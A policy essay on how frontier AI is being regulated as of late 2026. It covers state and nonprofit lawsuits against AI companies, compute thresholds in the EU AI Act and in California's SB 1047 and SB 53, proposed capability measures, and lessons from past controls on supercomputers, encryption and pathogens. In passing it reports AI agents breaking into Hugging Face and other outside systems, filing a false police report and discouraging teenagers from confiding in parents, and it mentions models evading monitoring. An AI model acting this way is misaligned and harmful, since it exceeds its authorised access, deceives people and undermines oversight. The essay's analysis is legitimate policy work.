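Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of breaking state consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they told it. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

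The states' consumer protection claims against OpenAI do not require a forecast of AI capabilities. Such cases mainly concern whether a company misled people about what it was selling, and the states accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose risks it knew about. Consumer protection and negligence law together create conflicting incentives. A company that publishes its bad test results is safer from a charge of deception, but it gives future plaintiffs evidence that it foresaw the harm.

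Such suits can change how an industry behaves. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. Levy notes that Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, though they had no duty to do so.

Some of the October suits also target future capabilities. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that certain states want judges to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless it can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. The alleged harm comes from a chatbot talking to lonely or ill people, none of whom encountered that capability, so a judge could find every allegation true and still see no connection between the harm and the remedy.

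Florida made a similar move in its own suit, filed in June 2026, which has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Walker and Lotz (2026), *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, the motion cites the Hugging Face hack, an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site, and reports of tens of thousands of other incidents. Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have done real-world harm. OpenAI had recently announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models, so the motion may test a restriction the company had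 already accepted. The judge had not ruled on the motion by mid-November.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, a coalition of other states took the milder step of demanding that OpenAI stop the kind of tests that had led to it until the company showed it could run them in a controlled way, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office. The demand responds to a demonstrated failure and includes a condition for ending the restriction.

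### A suit over harm that people predict

The nonprofits' case, filed in San Francisco on 12 November, relies far more heavily on projections. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Because they seek an order, not damages, nobody has to calculate the size of a future catastrophe, but the judge must still seriously consider how likely one is.

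The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property, a hard condition to meet when the main harm hasn't happened. They claim that the companies forced them to divert resources from other work. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*.

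Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. They include developing superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The nonprofits have a stronger case on the hacking because it has already happened. They allege that agents tried to break into a university library's systems and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a judge could forbid unsafe tests without deciding whether AI might end civilisation.

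A general freeze would require much more, because judges don't normally issue an order to prevent harm that is merely possible. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in federal court must show that irreparable harm is likely to get an order before trial. State courts have their own versions of the test. The executives' warnings help the nonprofits, because the defendants can hardly dismiss their own leaders as alarmists. But a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes badly doesn't show that the next model is likely to cause a disaster. An order against five companies would also leave developers in China free to continue.

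The complaint also describes a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the health or comfort of a whole community, such as polluting a river. The complaint cites both past incidents and the potential for future harm, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit, reported by CBS News, that instead accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI down.

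### Federal bills

Congress could replace this patchwork with one rule, and senators have proposed opposing ones. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI, provided the developers publish what they know about how their models work and fail. Companies would then have to disclose foreseeable failures to gain protection, whereas such disclosures now serve as evidence against them.

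Swenson reported that Congress had not yet regulated AI by November 2026. Democrats had just won back control of Congress in the midterm elections and were stressing the need to act.

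## What licensing and disclosure laws use as their trigger

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier models. These laws require developers to assess risks and disclose information, and they mostly use training compute to decide which developers are covered. None requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, so none is a licensing law in the strict sense. The table compares them with California's vetoed SB 1047.

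| Law | What brings a developer under it | Kind of trigger | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Proxy, which evidence about capability can override | Demand risk assessments and incident reports; restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Proxy, then a forecast of harm before release | Sue to stop a dangerous release |
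| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Proxy | Require disclosure and fine those who fail to comply |
| New York and Illinois laws | Frontier developers, on California's model | Proxy | Require disclosure |

### The European presumption

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Nobody can measure these capabilities precisely, so the Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute as a proxy. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will.

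A developer can usually work out how much computation a training run will use before the run starts, when there is no model to test. Suppose it has 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. Together the chips do 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so they reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290.

The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, by considering benchmark results, training data and the number of users. It can also change the threshold without a new law. These corrections depend on somebody noticing the error, but they make the European trigger more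 flexible than the American ones.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have restricted releases more directly. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer would have judged this risk itself, and the attorney general could have sued a developer that judged badly.

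An earlier draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* gave tests a larger role, letting developers avoid most duties by showing that their model lacked hazardous capabilities. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes amendments that removed this exemption and let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. A later version of the bill assigned the yearly updates to the Government Operations Agency. The agency could have changed the compute figure but not the $100 million minimum cost, so the bill would still not have covered a cheap model like DeepSeek's.

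Newsom gave three main reasons for his veto. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could create a "false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones proved just as dangerous. It also applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. Finally, he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, though he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe.

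His first objection has held up, as DeepSeek's model showed within months. The second is sound for a system that screens job applicants, because the harm depends on how the system is used. It is weaker for a model that can help a novice make a weapon, since that model is dangerous wherever a malicious user can reach it.

### Disclosure in three states

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two decisions are fairly consistent because the bills place different burdens on the developer of a harmless model that meets the threshold. Under SB 53 the developer spends some staff time writing a report, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to defend its decision to release the model.

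California's law covers anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, as the National Law Review explains, and all such developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new one. The computing counted for a model includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

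According to another California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no standards for these documents. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak plan, though the state can fine it up to $1 million for violating that plan.

California set a later trigger for incident reports. If a developer loses control of a model, the incident counts as critical only if somebody dies or is injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a model's unrequested actions demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and the break-in might well have met that test. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the choice of the narrower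 SB 53 a mistake. California may yet tighten its law. On 18 November 2026 the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. Illinois has also enacted requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting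 point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because the law produces the evidence that later rules will need. This approach works only if the important evidence reaches the state. The report says California must make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and the Hugging Face incident is a good example of one they had no right to be told about.

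### How quickly a compute threshold ages

Over time, a fixed computing threshold misses more of the capabilities lawmakers had in mind, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

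Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, cites an older estimate of threefold a year and calculates 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a several-fold gain each year, possibly tenfold or more. The table applies these rates to a capability that now takes 10^26 operations.

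| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Months until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (doubles every 16 months) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 53 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 |

The higher figures include improvements made after initial training, and they measure how little compute developers need to match an existing model. This is what matters for a law meant to keep a known danger under supervision. The threefold estimate covers only initial training, from 2012 to 2023.

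In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. A colleague confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion. One reply pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos, could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

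Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, so SB 53 did not require transparency reports for them. Anthropic publishes them anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods would not have to. If Anthropic had trained no models above the law's compute threshold, it would not count as a frontier developer.

A lower threshold brings in more small companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, raised this problem days before Kaplan's post, when he objected to a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he thought it would burden smaller developers and help rich ones, since leading models use about 10^27. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that many leading models are much closer to 10^25 than Sacks claimed.

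Lawmakers also have to decide whether a threshold should track the most advanced models or a particular dangerous ability. The EU's definition follows the most advanced models, so older ones may no longer qualify as newer ones improve. But a model that can guide a novice in making a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears. To keep covering that ability, the compute threshold would have to fall sixfold a year. In three years it would be below 5 × 10^23 operations, which 150 of the chips in the earlier example could reach in about three months. The law would then cover universities and small firms, for which notifying an agency would be a more reasonable requirement than an expensive audit.

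### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed in November that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Under his plan, laboratories would promise not to go below each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Because loss measures the trained model directly, it reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not.

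Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different data.

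*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports two more objections from Kaplan. The first is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. The second is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will acquire aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

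He would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators with access to the company's internal work would help check them. These measure danger better than a count of operations does, but a developer can test a model's overall capability and its ability to evade monitoring only once the model exists.

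A finished model's test results also depend on computing power. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use during a test changes which tasks it can solve. A law triggered by a test score would therefore have to set a computing limit for the test, and a well-funded attacker might exceed it.

### Why lawmakers still use compute

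California's instructions for revising SB 53 explain much of the appeal of training compute as a trigger. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three. Developers plan it in advance and can estimate it by multiplication, and inspectors can check the figure against chip purchases and electricity use. Kaplan's preferred measures are hard to determine before training and hard for outsiders to verify.

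The EU relied on the same reasoning. The AI Act's preamble notes that developers have to allocate computing power before they train a model, so they can know before training ends that it will cross the compute threshold. A test of the finished model would come too late to trigger a duty to guard it against theft.

Compute is a defensible way to choose which developers to examine, with tests deciding what happens next, but it is hard to defend as a measure of danger. The more a rule restricts developers solely because of their compute, the more Kaplan's figures count against it. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature, once a year. With sixfold annual gains, a threshold that was right at one review is far out of date by the next.

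### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's rules for companies that spend heavily on research would avoid the problem. The rules would cover everything such a company does, including how it guards its models and uses them internally. Training more efficiently wouldn't exempt a company, because companies usually spend the savings on more research. This approach now looks like a considerably better fit for Anthropic than a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

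SB 53's revenue test already uses part of the idea, but revenue is a poor choice. A laboratory that raised billions from investors and sold nothing would face only the lighter duties, whereas a test based on research spending would cover it. Either test would miss a small team that copies a leading model cheaply. A spending test would also give companies a reason to move research spending into affiliates, so it would need to count affiliates' spending, as SB 53 does with revenue.

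Regulators could also measure how a company develops AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. A sharp rise in that share could trigger closer supervision before any new model existed. But the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and no company should be able to use its own ratings to decide whether a law applies to it.

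### Proposals to let government block a model

Amodei's June proposal for outside testing and a power to block models uses two triggers in sequence, first compute and then the results of tests for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reports that Anthropic published the idea in a policy framework that month.

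A confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October narrowed officials' power to block models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), they could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This threshold resembles SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but California uses its definition to determine what companies write about, while the draft uses the threshold to limit what the state may prohibit. Officials would still have to forecast harm from test results, and the laboratory trial with novices showed how badly experts can do that.

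A power to block is milder than a licence because the developer may proceed unless officials object, instead of having to wait for their approval. American drug law uses both. A company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. A blocking power without a waiting period would be of little use for models with downloadable weights, because an objection after release comes too late.

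The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The compute threshold, a proxy for capability, would trigger the testing, but a bad result would not by itself stop a release. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are also pending in Congress. Any of these bills that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

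Amodei again urged Congress to regulate AI on 30 November. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* in the conservative magazine National Review, reports that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### Legal limits on American licensing

A president can't create a general licensing system without Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Agencies can't easily use old statutes to create one either, because the Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Existing laws give the government narrower powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June 2026.

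Congress could pass a licensing law, but the First Amendment might limit it. American courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires permission to publish. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, since no person writes or reads them. A developer that publishes its weights would have a stronger First Amendment argument than one that sells access to a service, so a licensing law might be hardest to defend for open models.

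Disclosure rules face a milder version of the same objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Courts more readily accept requirements to state plain facts, so the parts of SB 53 that require test results and incident reports are more likely to survive a challenge than any that require a company's opinion about catastrophic risk. Congress could also override the state laws with a federal one.

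### Models that stay inside the company

European regulators have more power, but it may not extend to a model that its developer hasn't released. In October 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, having decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The questions covered the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Fines could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

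The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

The text gives the Commission some support. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and they may have to notify officials before training ends. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they never meant to test anything on outside computers, and that a duty that applies to a model on the market doesn't extend to a different model that was not for sale. The Commission's case seems strongest if the model in a test was an early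 version of one the company later sold in Europe.

The Act would be much weaker against a developer that kept its best model for its own research. Under the Act's preamble, a model doesn't count as on the market if a company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that using AI to design better AI fits that description, at least until it sells the result.

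California's law is clearer on this point but gives the state weaker powers. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Officials could learn from a summary that a company's unreleased model was dangerous, but the law doesn't let them make the company stop using it.

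## What earlier controls on dual-use technology show

Regulators used computing power as a stand-in for danger long before anyone measured the computation used to train AI models. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers according to their theoretical speed, and within eight years it had raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. Fast computers are a dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian uses and military or criminal ones. So are encryption, genetic engineering, research on dangerous viruses and much of industrial chemistry. Governments or scientists have tried to control all of them, sometimes in response to forecasts of harm and sometimes after an attack, and enough time has passed to judge most of the results.

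### Fast computers

American officials wanted to keep hostile countries from using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. They could not watch every buyer, so they set a threshold based on a proxy, the computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which an exporter could calculate from the hardware alone. Selling a faster machine abroad could require a licence and conditions such as round-the-clock surveillance. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace how the threshold rose.

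| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer, agreed with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

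The 1996 limit came largely from a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that a limit made sense only if three things were true:

1. Some important military tasks need a very fast computer.
2. Hostile countries have the skills to carry out those tasks.
3. Governments can in practice control who gets such computers.

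They then looked for the range in which a useful limit could lie. The lower end was the speed of the fastest computer that nobody could track, because it was small, easy to upgrade and sold by many dealers. They assumed that a new model became impossible to track about two years after its launch. They estimated the lower end at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

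For the top of the range, they asked military engineers for the smallest computer on which each task was practical. One group of tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included detailed weather forecasts for military operations, needed at least about 10,000. A limit just under 7,000 would therefore cover nearly all the tasks that officials could still protect.

Both ends of the range move, because the uncontrollable level rises as computers improve and better algorithms reduce the speed a given task needs. Controls stop working for a task when the two levels meet. On the study's figures, tasks that needed 10,000 MTOPS would be within almost anyone's reach by about 1998. Goodman and colleagues thought the two levels had already met for the design of a working nuclear weapon, and they urged the government to repeat the study at least once a year.

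They were forecasting when a rule would stop working, which is easier to check than a forecast of harm. For each dangerous task, an AI regulator could similarly ask whether a model that anyone can download can already do it and, if not, how soon one will be able to.

Their forecast was right about the direction but missed how people would get the extra speed. They had given little attention to clusters of linked computers, a gap they acknowledged. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by 1999, more than twice the August 2000 limit. Clusters were harder to run than single machines, though, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not provide comparable capabilities.

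Officials also raised the export limits on fast computers despite weak evidence. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the Stanford study for offering no empirical support for its claim that these computers were uncontrollable, and for failing to assess what countries of concern could do with them, as it had been asked to do. The study's principal author blamed a lack of government data.

A December 2001 report to Congress justified raising the export limit on computer speed to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten named companies would make servers of that speed widely available by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors called the companies and found only one that made them. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which wanted the higher limit. Forecasts used to loosen a rule need to be checked as carefully as those used to impose it.

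The controls took up exporters' time and lost them sales, though the burden fell quickly as the limits rose. The government issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Enforcement was uneven. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers, and until 1998 China did not let American officials check how buyers there used American machines. The limit also covered some ordinary products. Apple's Power Mac G4 briefly counted as a supercomputer, and Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes the television advertisement in which Apple surrounded it with tanks.

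Removing the rule was harder than raising the number in it. A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase to Congress. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard remained, but he kept them because the law required it. The House voted against repeal in 2003, by 217 to 207. A year later an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many desktops would have exceeded the 1996 limit. This supports Ball's worry about path dependency. The rule still did some good, since hostile countries rarely managed to acquire Western supercomputers covertly during the Cold War, according to Goodman and colleagues.

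### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government treated it as a munition for decades, and an exporter needed a separate licence for each customer. Officials knew what encryption could do, and they projected that if foreigners could easily buy it, American intelligence agencies would no longer be able to read messages they were used to reading.

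*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how the export rule came to depend on key length. In 1992 the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a software company, to approve products quickly if their keys had no more than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 (2^16) times harder to find than a 40-bit one. Even in 1992 a personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month.

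The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government had adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys. In July 1998 EFF, a digital rights group, announced that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tried 88 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in under 13 seconds. Two months later the government loosened export controls on 56-bit products. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys, and the same machine would have needed about 10^20 years to try them all.

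Foreign companies had meanwhile filled the gap. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development was spreading to more countries. Its survey covered 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). Volunteers also shared strong encryption as source code, the human-readable form of a program. While a grand jury was investigating Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, and the government did not challenge the publication.

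Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish his encryption code online, persuaded a federal appeals court in 1999 that the export rules violated his right to free speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never did because the government had changed the rules. The case therefore did not settle whether publishing code is protected speech, and developers who publish model weights may raise the question again.

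The government relaxed its encryption controls in January 2000, when it stopped relying mainly on key length and freed most mass-market products after a single review. A National Research Council panel of 16 experts, 13 of them with security clearances, had already recommended looser controls in 1996, concluding that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks.

The limits on exporting strong encryption also weakened security inside the United States, because American software companies made more than half their sales abroad and few wanted to maintain a strong version for home and a weak one for export. Some of the damage lasted much longer than the rule. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the short export keys of the 1990s, because the software still supported them.

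Diffie and Landau nevertheless think the policy succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. It worked while governments were nearly the only customers and a few companies were the only suppliers, and it failed once the internet gave millions of people a reason to want encryption and an easy way to copy it. Frontier AI already has millions of customers, but only a few companies can build it.

### Recombinant DNA

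Officials loosened the rules on computers and encryption because the technology had already spread beyond their control, while biologists loosened their rules on genetic engineering because the danger they feared did not appear.

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next.

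Scientists had no evidence that recombinant DNA research had caused harm, so they classified experiments by their guessed risk. Most work could resume if the laboratory's precautions matched that risk, but the experiments that seemed most dangerous had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines based precautions on the type of experiment because nobody could yet measure the danger. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility, and some experiments also required bacteria that scientists had weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

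Scientists then tested the fears. Specialists at a 1977 workshop concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In an experiment that NIH scientists published in 1979, mice fed live bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus did not become infected. The NIH began loosening its guidelines at the end of 1978 and continued in the early 1980s, until most routine work needed little more than good laboratory practice. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that he knew of no public health hazard from the countless experiments since Asilomar.

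The precaution did delay some research. In 1978 a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a laboratory at Porton Down in England to meet the guidelines' containment requirements. The California company Genentech produced human insulin first by assembling the gene chemically, which the guidelines did not cover. But the delay was short compared with what a statute might have caused. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none, so the NIH could change the rules itself as results came in.

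The NIH guidelines legally bound only researchers with NIH money, although companies generally followed them. This worked partly because few companies were in the field and scientists could test the hazard safely in mice. Asilomar addressed accidents but not deliberate misuse, a risk that experiments on weakened bacteria could not settle.

### Enhanced pathogens

Research that might make a virus more dangerous has been much harder to regulate, because a single mistake could start a pandemic. News emerged in 2011 that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as humans do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics thought the experiments risked causing the kind of outbreak they were meant to help prevent.

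After several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in October 2014. The pause covered studies "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The trigger was a projection, since officials had to judge an experiment before anyone had done it. The pause also stopped work that worried few people, such as adapting the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test treatments, and the NIH later exempted some of those projects.

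In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing, case by case, any proposal that researchers could reasonably anticipate would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. The government did not define "reasonably anticipate", and in January 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that this left funding agencies to interpret the phrase for themselves.

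A May 2024 policy finally defined "reasonably anticipated" outcomes as those that people with relevant expertise would generally expect "with a non-trivial likelihood". This did not require high confidence, but it excluded outcomes that were technically possible yet highly unlikely. The policy gave no percentage, so two experts could agree that a result had a 3 per cent chance and still disagree about whether the rule applied.

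Even a clear definition would not cover results that no one anticipated. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported that they had added a gene for an immune-system protein to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, and some that had been vaccinated. Two other Australian immunologists argued in the same year that the result could have been predicted from earlier research. If so, whether a result counts as "reasonably anticipated" depends on which experts officials ask, much as the rating of an AI model's danger depends on who tests it.

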